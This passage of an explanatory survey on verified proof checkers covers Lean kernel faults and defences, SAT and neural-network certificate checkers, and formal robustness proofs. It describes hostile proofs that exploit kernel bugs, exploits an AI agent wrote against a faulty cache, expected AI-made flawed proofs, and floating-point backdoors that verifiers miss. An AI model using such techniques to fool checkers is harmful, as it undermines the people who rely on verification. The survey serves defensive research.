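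Running the commands in a stranger's file creates another problem. Lean lets a file define new notation and even change how Lean processes the word `theorem`, so the source code may not mean what it appears to mean. A metaprogram can also write to the disk and tamper with Lean itself.

The comparator tool deals with this by separating the statement from the proof. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data containing no executable code. Outside the sandbox, it runs the data through Lean's kernel, nanoda or both, and checks that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. This would have stopped the fault of 22 July, which could be exploited only when the malicious program and the kernel ran in the same process. It did not stop the fault of 28 July, because the invalid definition remained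 in the exported data. Comparator's users also have to trust the sandbox, comparator's code and their reading of the statement.

Adding a second kernel helps if the two have different faults. For six of the problems, the table shows which defence would have worked if each tool had been up to date.

| Repaired release | What was wrong | Defence that works |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Temporary names left in a definition | Comparator |
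| 28 July | Unchecked parameters of a data type | nanoda |
| 21 August | Cache that changed the result of a comparison | nanoda |
| 21 August | Proofs treated as ordinary data | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Counter that wrapped around | nanoda, or another kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
| 14 September | Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | Listing the axioms |

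The chance that two kernels both accept a false proof can be much higher than the product of their failure rates. The product is right for an honest author, who would have to hit two unrelated bugs by accident, but a hostile author can look for both bugs and write a proof that combines them, as Kumar's did. Some kernels also share code or ideas. Lean4Lean had the fault of 28 July because its treatment of data types was a port of the official kernel's.

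The Lean Kernel Arena gives developers a common set of tests for finding such faults. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel judged every proof correctly. nanoda and Lean4Lean also rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but Lean4Lean accepted only 143 of the valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. A perfect score shows that a kernel handles the known attacks, but is only weak evidence that it would withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet.

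The Arena also has 30 tests with no expected result, on which kernels may differ. Some exist because nobody has written a description of Lean's logic complete enough to settle every corner case. Thomas complains that the kernel's behaviour in effect defines the logic.

Extra checking adds little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute. Another tool, Breitner's lean-inductive-models, translates Lean's data types into simpler ones and checks the translation, which moves Lean some way towards HOL Light's design. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for the faulty cache.

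Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether all this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and they take at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. A subtly wrong statement would count, as would a kernel fault. Max expects training pressure to produce such a proof.

Thomas also expects AI systems to find more kernel faults, but he thinks people would expose a false proof quickly. Anyone can load the exported data into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. For instance, if someone prints the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and feeds it back to Lean, the front end reports an error. He worries most about very large proofs, where a small exploit is hard to find. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has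 13 million lines.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

A kernel is a checker with an unusually clear rule, so researchers can try to prove it correct like any other checker. Three projects have done much of this work.

Lean4Lean is a kernel for Lean written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives two reasons for the choice. Users can look inside the kernel with tools they already know, and, unlike a kernel in Rust or Scala, it is written in a language made for proofs as well as programs. In Lean, a statement is a kind of type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking a type. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, gives the theorem that the project is working towards:

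```text
if typecheck(e) returns the type τ,
then e has type τ according to the rules of Lean's logic
```

This is soundness in the same sense as for the spending check, except that the specification is the rules of the logic. The proof is unfinished. According to Thomas, data types nested inside one another are among the last parts without a formal treatment, and the fault of 28 July was in this part. A complete proof would have to show that every parameter has a valid type, and any attempt to prove this for the ported code would have failed.

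MetaRocq, the older counterpart for Rocq, is further along. Its developers defined most of Rocq's logic in Rocq, wrote a type checker for it, and proved the checker sound and complete. Their version leaves out some features of the real kernel, including its module system. It is also a separate program, so the theorem doesn't cover the kernel that Rocq's users normally run.

Candle is a version of HOL Light whose developers, including Kumar, proved it correct in HOL4. Their proof covers the machine code, because they compiled Candle with CakeML, a verified compiler. Every theorem Candle produces is valid in HOL Light's logic, provided that the processor behaves as their model of it describes. HOL Light's small kernel made this proof much easier than it would be for Lean. However, Candle can't check Lean proofs, so it doesn't help with a checker already verified in Lean.

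Each of these proofs was itself checked by a kernel that nobody has fully verified. The circularity is limited because the people who wrote the proofs are honest, so the kernel would have to accept a wrong step through an accidental encounter with a fault, and because other kernels can check the proof again.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A logic is consistent if it can't prove a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs.

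Nobody can prove in Lean, without further assumptions, that everything provable in Lean's logic is true. Since `False` isn't true, the proof would also show that the logic never leads to `False`, and Gödel's theorem rules out proving this within Lean. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out proving that a program follows the rules of a logic. Lean4Lean aims for a proof of this kind, which leaves open whether the rules themselves are consistent. Projects that need a stronger result have to add an assumption. MetaRocq's developers take as an axiom that every calculation in Rocq's logic terminates, and Candle's proof assumes that a large enough collection of sets exists.

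Mathematicians can use a stronger system to argue that a proof assistant's logic is consistent. In 2019, Carneiro showed on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with some very large infinite sets that many mathematicians accept. That condition is still an assumption, but people have studied it for decades without finding a contradiction. The Lean faults of 2026 had more ordinary causes. De Moura described the one behind the Collatz "disproof" as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. A proof that the kernel follows its written rules would rule out bugs of that kind.

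## Checking the certificates of automatic solvers: SAT solvers and neural-network verifiers

Several of the projects described so far rely on automatic solvers. The seL4 team used two to compare machine code with C, and Cedar's analysis uses one to look for a request that two sets of policies treat differently. If the solver finds such a request, anyone can confirm it by trying it on both sets, but if it reports that none exists, the user has to trust its search through an enormous number of possibilities.

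Proving the solver itself correct would remove the need for this trust, but this is difficult in practice. SAT solvers answer questions about true-or-false variables. Researchers have built a few verified ones, but Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) noted in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* that these were not yet fast enough to compete with ordinary solvers. Marabou is a large program that answers questions about neural networks, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) considered a direct proof of it nearly infeasible in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. In both fields, researchers instead leave the solver unproved, have it produce a certificate with each answer, and prove the correctness of the much smaller program that checks the certificate.

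### A certificate that no solution exists

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. For example, the clause "a or not b" requires a to be true or b to be false. The solver looks for values that satisfy every clause. Engineers can express many questions about programs and chips this way. To find out whether the 32-bit spending check ever approves a payment above the limit, they could use one variable for each bit of the inputs and write clauses that describe the addition and the comparisons.

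If suitable values exist, they serve as the certificate. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the certificate has to be an argument. LRAT, a format introduced by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, breaks this argument into small steps. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with six clauses:

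```text
1.  a or b or c
2.  a or b or not c
3.  a or not b
4.  not a or b
5.  not a or not b or c
6.  not a or not b or not c
```

Each step of the certificate adds a clause and lists hints, the numbers of the earlier clauses the checker should use. The checker assumes the new clause is false and goes through the hinted clauses in order. Each of these clauses except the last must have only one way left to be satisfied, which fixes another value. The last clause must be false under the values fixed so far.

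| Step | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | a or b | 1, 2 | Assumes a and b are false. Clause 1 makes c true, so clause 2 is false. |
| 8 | a | 7, 3 | Assumes a is false. Clause 7 makes b true, so clause 3 is false. |
| 9 | not a or not b | 5, 6 | Assumes a and b are true. Clause 5 makes c true, so clause 6 is false. |
| 10 | not a | 9, 4 | Assumes a is true. Clause 9 makes b false, so clause 4 is false. |
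| 11 | (empty) | 8, 10 | Assumes nothing. Clause 8 makes a true, so clause 10 is false. |

No assignment satisfies the empty clause, so the checker accepts the certificate as soon as it confirms step 11. If the hints for step 8 had been 7 and 4, the checker would have rejected the certificate, because clause 4 is true when a is false.

This is sound because any values that satisfied all six original clauses would also satisfy clause 7, which follows from clauses 1 and 2, then clause 8, and so on up to the empty clause. No values satisfy the empty clause, so none satisfy the original six. The proof is an induction over the steps, as it was for the spending check. LRAT also allows steps whose clause doesn't follow from the earlier ones, if adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers can use these steps to discard solutions that are mirror images of others.

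Without the hints, the checker would have to search for the right clauses itself, which would make it slower and harder to verify. Many solvers write an older format that has no hints, and an unverified tool then adds them. This is safe because the checker still checks every step.

LRAT files also contain instructions to delete clauses that later steps don't need, which saves a great deal of memory. In one 491 GB certificate, Szeider found that at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any one time.

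### cake_lpr and its theorem about machine code

Tan and colleagues wrote cake_lpr, a checker for LRAT and for an extension whose more powerful steps can make certificates much shorter. For example, a proof that four pigeons don't fit into three holes, with one pigeon per hole, takes 12 lines in the extension but 264 lines after conversion to LRAT steps.

The checker's language is CakeML, which has a formal definition in HOL4 and a compiler that its developers proved correct there. Tan and colleagues started with a mathematical description of valid certificates, in which clauses are sets. They then wrote a checking procedure that uses lists, and finally a fast program that uses arrays and reads files. Refinement proofs connect the three, and the compiler's theorem extends the result to the machine code. In simplified form, the final theorem is:

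```text
if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT",
then the input file describes a formula that no values satisfy
```

The theorem also guarantees that the program terminates without crashing, although it may run out of memory. If the program rejects a certificate, the formula could still be unsatisfiable.

Because the theorem covers the machine code, users don't have to trust a compiler or, as with RockSalt, a translation done by hand. They still have to trust a model of the processor, assumptions about how the operating system handles files, and HOL4.

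The program also has to read the formula correctly. Tan and colleagues proved that if it prints a formula in the standard file format and reads the result, it gets the same formula back. Like lean-zip's round-trip theorem, this doesn't rule out a mistake that printing and reading share.

### The cost of verified checking

The table compares cake_lpr with lrat-check, an unverified checker written in C. The first row comes from Tan and colleagues, and the others come from Szeider, who used a different machine.

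| Problem | Size of certificate | lrat-check | cake_lpr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a chessboard that lacks two corners with dominoes | 499 MB | 9.3 seconds | 44.2 seconds |
| Colouring the links of a network, smaller case | 276 MB | 2.8 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Colouring the links of a network, larger case | 58.7 GB | 10.8 minutes | 43 minutes |

The verified checker took four to five times as long. On another set of problems, which used the extended format, it was about ten times slower than an unverified C program. These delays matter little when finding the answer takes much longer than checking it. For the 58.7 GB certificate, the solver took 294 minutes.

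A verified checker can be faster than an unverified one. Lammich's lrat_isa has an Isabelle proof that covers the program down to the intermediate code that a compiler turns into the executable. It checked the 276 MB certificate in 0.76 seconds, although it had the advantage of reading a more compact version of the file.

The organisers of the 2020 SAT Competition, in which developers compare their solvers, used cake_lpr to check claims that formulas were unsatisfiable. The 2026 competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to produce certificates, and lists cake_lpr among the verified checkers the organisers provide.

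A checker can also read a certificate while the solver is writing it, so the file need not be stored. Heule and Scheucher (2024) did this in *Happy Ending*, which established that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Sending the solver's output directly to cake_lpr added little time. When Szeider solved the problem again, the certificates totaled 174 terabytes. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), an announcement by a research group, describes a verified checker that keeps up with solvers spread over many processors and takes less than 20% longer than unverified checking.

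### Turning a certificate into a theorem

cake_lpr prints a line of text. To use its result in a larger Lean proof, someone has to add it as an axiom, and no proof connects the printed line to the statement of that axiom. Szeider wrote a tool that produces a Lean theorem about the formula instead.

Lean's kernel could check every step of the certificate, but an existing tool that works this way ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate. Szeider's tool therefore uses native evaluation, even though users then have to trust more code. The checker it runs is proved sound in Lean. On the 276 MB certificate, the import took about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa.

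Szeider imported all 174 terabytes of the hexagon certificates, and every check passed, but Szeider does not claim to have proved the theorem. The version of the tool used for the import gave data from different certificates the same name, so the axioms contradicted each other and the theorem would have been worthless as evidence. Szeider has since fixed the tool, but repeating the import would require solving the whole problem again.

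The solver may also have received the wrong formula. If engineers translate the overflowing spending check together with a specification whose arithmetic also wraps, cake_lpr will correctly confirm that no payment breaks the rule as specified. Szeider therefore recommends writing the translation in Lean and proving there that an unsatisfiable formula implies the intended statement.

### How Marabou rules out an unsafe output

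A neural-network verifier such as Marabou works with real numbers instead of true-or-false variables. The user specifies a range for each input and an unsafe range for the output. The verifier then searches for permitted inputs that lead to an unsafe output. The user can check any inputs it finds by running the network on them, but needs a certificate to check a report that there are none.

Much of a neural network's computation is multiplying values by fixed weights and adding the results. Marabou can describe these operations with linear equations, which can be solved efficiently. Units such as the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are harder to handle because they are not linear. Marabou can split the problem into two branches, one where the unit's input is at least zero and the output equals the input, and one where the input is at most zero and the output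 is zero. The unit is linear in each branch, but the number of branches can double with every split, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

Consider a toy network that receives a distance x between 0 and 10 and returns a speed y:

```text
h = ReLU(2x − 10)
y = x − h
```

A speed of 6 or more is unsafe. (A verifier could settle such a small problem without splitting, but larger problems often need it.) If the ReLU's input is at most zero, then h is 0 and y equals x. An unsafe speed would require both of these inequalities to hold:

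```text
10 − 2x ≥ 0        (the ReLU's input is at most zero)
  x − 6 ≥ 0        (the speed is unsafe)
```

Adding twice the second constraint to the first eliminates x and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no x satisfies both.

If the ReLU's input is at least zero, then h is 2x − 10 and y is 10 − x. The inequalities become 2x − 10 ≥ 0 and 4 − x ≥ 0. Adding twice the second to the first gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false. Both branches lead to a contradiction, so the network never returns an unsafe speed.

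The certificate for each branch is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 2. A checker only has to multiply, add and check the sign of the result. The multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker's soundness requires only the easier half of the lemma, which says that if the multipliers lead to a false statement, the inequalities have no solution.

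Marabou's certificates contain multipliers for the network's equations, and the checker combines these with the permitted ranges. In the toy network's first branch, let z be the ReLU's input. The equations are 2x − 10 − z = 0 and x − h − y = 0. With the multipliers −1 and 2, they add up to:

```text
10 + z − 2h − 2y = 0
```

But z is at most 0, h is 0 and y is at least 6, so the left side is at most −2. The vector (−1, 2) is the certificate for this branch.

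A full certificate is a tree with a split at each fork and a vector at the end of each branch. It may also contain lemmas that narrow the range of a value. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 3, its output is also at most 3. Each lemma comes with a vector that justifies the range it starts from.

### The checker in Imandra

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 leaves it unchanged. If a program then subtracts 10,000,000,000,000,000 and 0.5, it gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. A checker that tests for a negative total could therefore accept an invalid certificate. The numbers in a real certificate are usually much smaller, but rounding can still change the sign of a total close to zero.

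Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a prover. It calculates exactly, and the researchers could prove theorems about the same code that they ran. They proved that:

- if the multipliers give an impossible total, the branch has no solution;
- any solution to the original problem must lie in one of the two branches of a ReLU split;
- all eight kinds of lemma that Marabou uses about ReLU units are valid.

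Imandra found the proofs for the eight kinds of lemma automatically. The researchers also showed on paper that their checker can convert every genuine vector from Marabou into the form it needs. A mistake in that argument could make the checker reject good certificates but not accept bad ones, because the checker tests the converted vector.

In 2024, they left to future work a proof that the whole checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a tree, no permitted input leads to an unsafe output. The three results above don't establish this. For example, they would all remain true even if a faulty program used the ranges from one branch when checking the other.

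The new checker was also roughly 2,000 times slower than the C++ one. On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, it took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Both accepted every certificate, so the experiment revealed no errors in the C++ program. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023), used different queries and found an Imandra version about 150 times slower than the C++ one.

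### Why SAT checking is more practical

The difference is partly in the arithmetic. An LRAT checker works with whole numbers and true-or-false values, so it never has to round. A checker for Marabou has to multiply and add fractions, and exact fractions can need more and more digits as the calculation goes on.

Desmartin and colleagues think that much of the delay comes from storing data in lists, which they chose because lists are easy to reason about. A program has to step through 999 entries of a list to reach the thousandth. Tan and colleagues also used lists in an intermediate version of cake_lpr, then proved that a faster version with arrays gives correct results. The same approach could probably speed up the Imandra checker, but it would require another refinement proof.

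SAT researchers also benefit from shared formats and from competition rules that require certificates. Several groups have written verified checkers, and each can check certificates from many solvers. In 2023, Marabou's researchers knew of no other neural-network verifier that produced proofs.

A check that takes a few minutes may be acceptable for a network that rarely changes, even if it takes a hundred times as long as finding the answer. The same check is a greater burden for engineers who retrain a network often and must check hundreds of properties each time.

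A faster checker would still confirm only a claim about the network as the query describes it. If someone entered the toy network's unsafe speed as 60 instead of 6, Marabou could produce a valid certificate for a useless property. If the query contained the weights from before the last round of training, the certificate would apply to the old network. Even with the right weights, the certificate applies to a network that calculates exactly, whereas the deployed network normally rounds its results.

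## Proving properties of a neural network itself

In the cases so far, the checker was ordinary code, even when AI agents wrote it. For some safety rules, nobody knows how to write such code. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from giving harmful answers may train a classifier, a neural network that reads each answer and labels it harmful or harmless. If this label decides whether the user sees the answer, the classifier is a safety checker. A soundness theorem for it would have to establish that every answer it labels harmless is harmless.

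### Stating the rule

An accurate image classifier can change its label after a change to the image that no person would notice. The property that rules this out is called robustness, and it has a precise definition. A network is robust around an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if:

```text
for every input x′ within distance ε of x,
the network gives x′ the same label as x
```

This definition of robustness does not require the label to be correct. A classifier that labels every text harmless is robust around every input at every distance. Similarly, a compressor that returns its input unchanged satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem. A proof of robustness is therefore useful mainly around inputs whose correct label we already know.

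Engineers can state stronger properties when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a family of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another one. The networks take five measurements of distance, angle and speed, and return one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a property written by the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each part of this requirement can be written as a range for an input or a comparison between outputs.

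"This text is harmless" has no agreed formal definition. Whether a description of a poison is harmful can depend on who reads it and why, and people disagree about particular cases. Robustness is also harder to apply to text, because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Researchers can get around the second problem by working with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. A verifier can prove that the label stays the same throughout a small region of these numbers. But somebody still has to connect the region to actual sentences. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides a proof about a program that contains a network into three steps:

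1. The network has some property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with this property, together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, solves the real problem acceptably.
3. Any program that uses an acceptable solution is safe.

The second step mostly involves scaling measurements for ACAS Xu. For text, it would require showing that the region contains the rewordings that matter, but people often can't interpret the numbers in an embedding.

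A statistical guarantee avoids defining harm and relies on people's labels instead. Suppose people label m randomly chosen texts that played no part in training, and the classifier disagrees with them on a share e. A standard theorem then gives, with 95% confidence:

```text
error rate on further texts  ≤  e + √(ln 20 / 2m)
```

With 10,000 texts, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. MLCert, which Bagnall and Stewart presented in 2019, includes Coq proofs of bounds like this, and its developers applied it to networks that recognise handwritten characters. The formula above works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers. Like the bound from Cedar's random tests, it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

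### Size

Even a property that is easy to state can be hard to prove. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such network could therefore be used to solve every SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The connection with SAT is easy to see, because a ReLU can represent a clause. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), the clause "a or b or not c" becomes:

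```text
1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))
```

If at least one of the three conditions holds, the ReLU's input is zero or less and the result is 1. If none holds, the result is 0. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, but additional units can exclude this, since ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is 0 or 1. All these results can reach their maximum at once exactly when the SAT problem has a solution.

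NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and SAT solvers still solve many enormous formulas. The best public evidence of what people try to verify about neural networks is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tests still include ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark. The table lists some of the networks and their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

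| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

Researchers entered these networks, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but they are tiny.

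Most of the properties concern a single network, such as the robustness of an image classifier or the safety of a controller. In 2026, the competition added a specification format that can also express relations between several networks. The older format was also hard to review. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line definition of robustness became a file of a couple of thousand lines for one image.

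The published rules require a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, but they don't require a certificate from a tool that reports a proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. A claimed proof is judged wrong if another tool finds a valid counterexample; otherwise, a false claim can go unnoticed. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its high score suggests that its answers are usually right, but because AI wrote it so quickly, it is also a good candidate for the independently checked certificates described in the previous section.

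### Arithmetic

Most proofs about networks use real numbers, while the networks themselves run on floating-point numbers, where the order of an addition can change its result. The usual 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets:

```text
16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216  =  0
16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1  =  1
```

The first sum loses the 1 to rounding before the large numbers cancel. In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums give 1.

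Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They searched for images that a verifier certified as robust but that were very close to a change of label. Rounding in the running network then produced a different label within the permitted distance. The verifier's claim was false for the running network because it was based on idealised arithmetic.

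An attacker who builds the network can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a hidden unit to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The unit calculates a sum like the ones above, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoor when run at the precision where the network behaved normally.

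Other versions reacted to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, a network got 0.11% of digits right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. All the verifiers detected that backdoor. They all missed another version that only a few orders of addition would trigger, although none of the eight environments in the experiment triggered it either.

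These networks were designed to mislead. In networks built without that aim, rounding usually matters only near a boundary between labels. Such borderline cases still occur often enough that the competition changed its rules for them in 2026. The organisers now run every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of a standard program. If the program's output falls outside the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that claimed the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the standard program also rounds its results.

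A sound verifier has to cover the calculation the deployed network actually performs, so using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help. Szász and colleagues show that one common method, which calculates a range for each value, is sound if the network always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses that order and the same rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which they suspect is NP-hard. Another option is to change the network to use whole-number formats with a limited rounding error.

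### Bounds inside Lean

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) designed *TorchLean*, a Lean library, so that the same definition of a network could be used to train it, run it and prove its properties. This avoids a common source of error, in which an engineer exports the network to another format and the verifier analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs.

The library proves properties by calculating bounds. The toy speed controller from the previous section illustrates two of its methods. For a distance x between 0 and 10, the controller computes h = ReLU(2x − 10) and the speed y = x − h. A speed of 6 or more is unsafe.

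The simplest method gives each value a range. The ReLU's input lies between −10 and 10, so h lies between 0 and 10, and y lies between −10 and 10. These ranges don't prove safety because the method treats x and h as unrelated, just as the eBPF verifier lost track of the relation between n and 800 − n.

A better method, called CROWN, keeps linear relations between the values. For any number α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Choosing α = ½ gives:

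```text
h  ≥  ½(2x − 10)  =  x − 5
y  =  x − h  ≤  5
```

The proof shows that the speed is always safe without splitting the problem into branches. With α = 0, the same method would show only that y is at most 10. An unverified program can search for good values of α, and the checker only has to confirm the bounds that follow from them.

In Lean, simple ranges proved none of 30 queries about a network for handwritten digits, and CROWN proved 6. An outside program with better-tuned values of α reported 13, but the extra results don't count as Lean results until Lean has checked the bounds. Lean calculated even the 6 in its fast floating-point arithmetic, which its kernel can't reason about, so unlike ordinary theorems, they depend on the runtime.

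TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, which Lean can reason about. One step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this definition, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python software. The proofs do not cover code for graphics processors, and George and colleagues say engineers have to test the assumption that this code matches the definitions.

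*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, an earlier project that applied Lean to training. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters according to gradients, which measure how each parameter affects the error. Certigrad estimates these gradients by random sampling, and its developers proved that the estimates are correct on average, assuming exact arithmetic. TorchLean has a related theorem about gradients. Both results show that the training software calculates what it should, but they don't establish how the trained network will behave, so software without bugs can still train a bad classifier.

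### A verified certifier for individual answers

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) measure the network's sensitivity once, then use that measurement to check the robustness of each answer as it arrives. They do this because proving robustness separately around every possible input would take too long.

A network gives every label a score and chooses the highest. Let L be a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. Moving the input by a distance ε changes the gap by at most ε × L, so the label can't change if, for every other label:

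```text
score of chosen label − score of other label  >  ε × L
```

Suppose L is 6 and ε is 0.3. The gap can shrink by at most 1.8, so the certifier accepts an answer that leads by 2 and refuses one that leads by 1.5. The refused answer may still be robust, because L describes the worst case for the whole network.

To calculate L, the certifier finds the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance, and multiplies these factors together. (A ReLU never increases a distance.) An earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues used a popular method that approaches each factor from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certifier accepts too much. Tobler and colleagues use a newer method that approaches from above. The difference shows in a layer that triples one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, so that the true factor is 3:

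| Iterations | Older method, starting from (1, 1) | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

If the older method happened to start from (0, 1), it would return 1 however long it ran.

The unverified certifier also had bugs. It approved any answer whose scores were all equal, at every distance, even though the slightest change could alter such an answer. It underestimated L for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. At a distance of 1.58, the certifier then reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had approved.

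They wrote and proved the replacement in the automatic verifier Dafny. Dafny has no small kernel to check its proofs, so users have to trust more software than with a proof assistant. The proof also takes several facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors.

For a network with eight hidden layers of 128 units that recognises handwritten digits, calculating L took 17 minutes. Each answer then took about 8 milliseconds to check. The verified certifier approved 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, almost as many as the unverified one, which approved 95.76%.

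The results were worse for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Calculating L took 19 hours, and the network was both correct and certified on only 35.95% of the photographs, even at a smaller distance. The best unverified methods reach 78.1%, using more advanced types of network. The verified certifier supports only simple ReLU networks, and the ones in these tests were specially trained to keep L small. Its theorem describes a network that calculates with real numbers, so it doesn't cover the difference between real-number and computer arithmetic that Szász and colleagues exploited.

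### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Robustness proofs cover inputs near a given input, but one can also try to prove how often a network is right across all possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list.

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which gives the exact figure. There are 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies that count by 64, so the proof soon becomes impossibly long.

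A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. For example, a network might find the largest number in a list by giving larger numbers more weight and then copying the number with the most weight. A proof could bound how much weight the smaller numbers ever receive, and how much this can disturb the copying, without running the network on every list. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a program that calculates the bound from the network's parameters.

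Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than longer ones. This drop was smaller when the proof reflected more faithfully what the network did, so a better understanding of the network made better short proofs possible. The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network's parameters that have no apparent purpose and mostly cancel out when the network runs. A short proof can't account for how they cancel, so it has to assume the worst-case error from each one, and these errors add up.

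Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times as fast as trying every input. This is progress on explaining these networks, but a language model would require far more than a threefold saving on such a small task.

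### What can be proved of a language model

Some theorems apply to language models of any size because they hold for all parameter values. For example, one can prove that in a model with a correct causal mask, the calculation for one word never depends on later words. TorchLean proves that a faster way of organising a transformer's attention calculation is mathematically equal to the standard definition. Statistical bounds also apply at any size, as long as future inputs resemble the sample.

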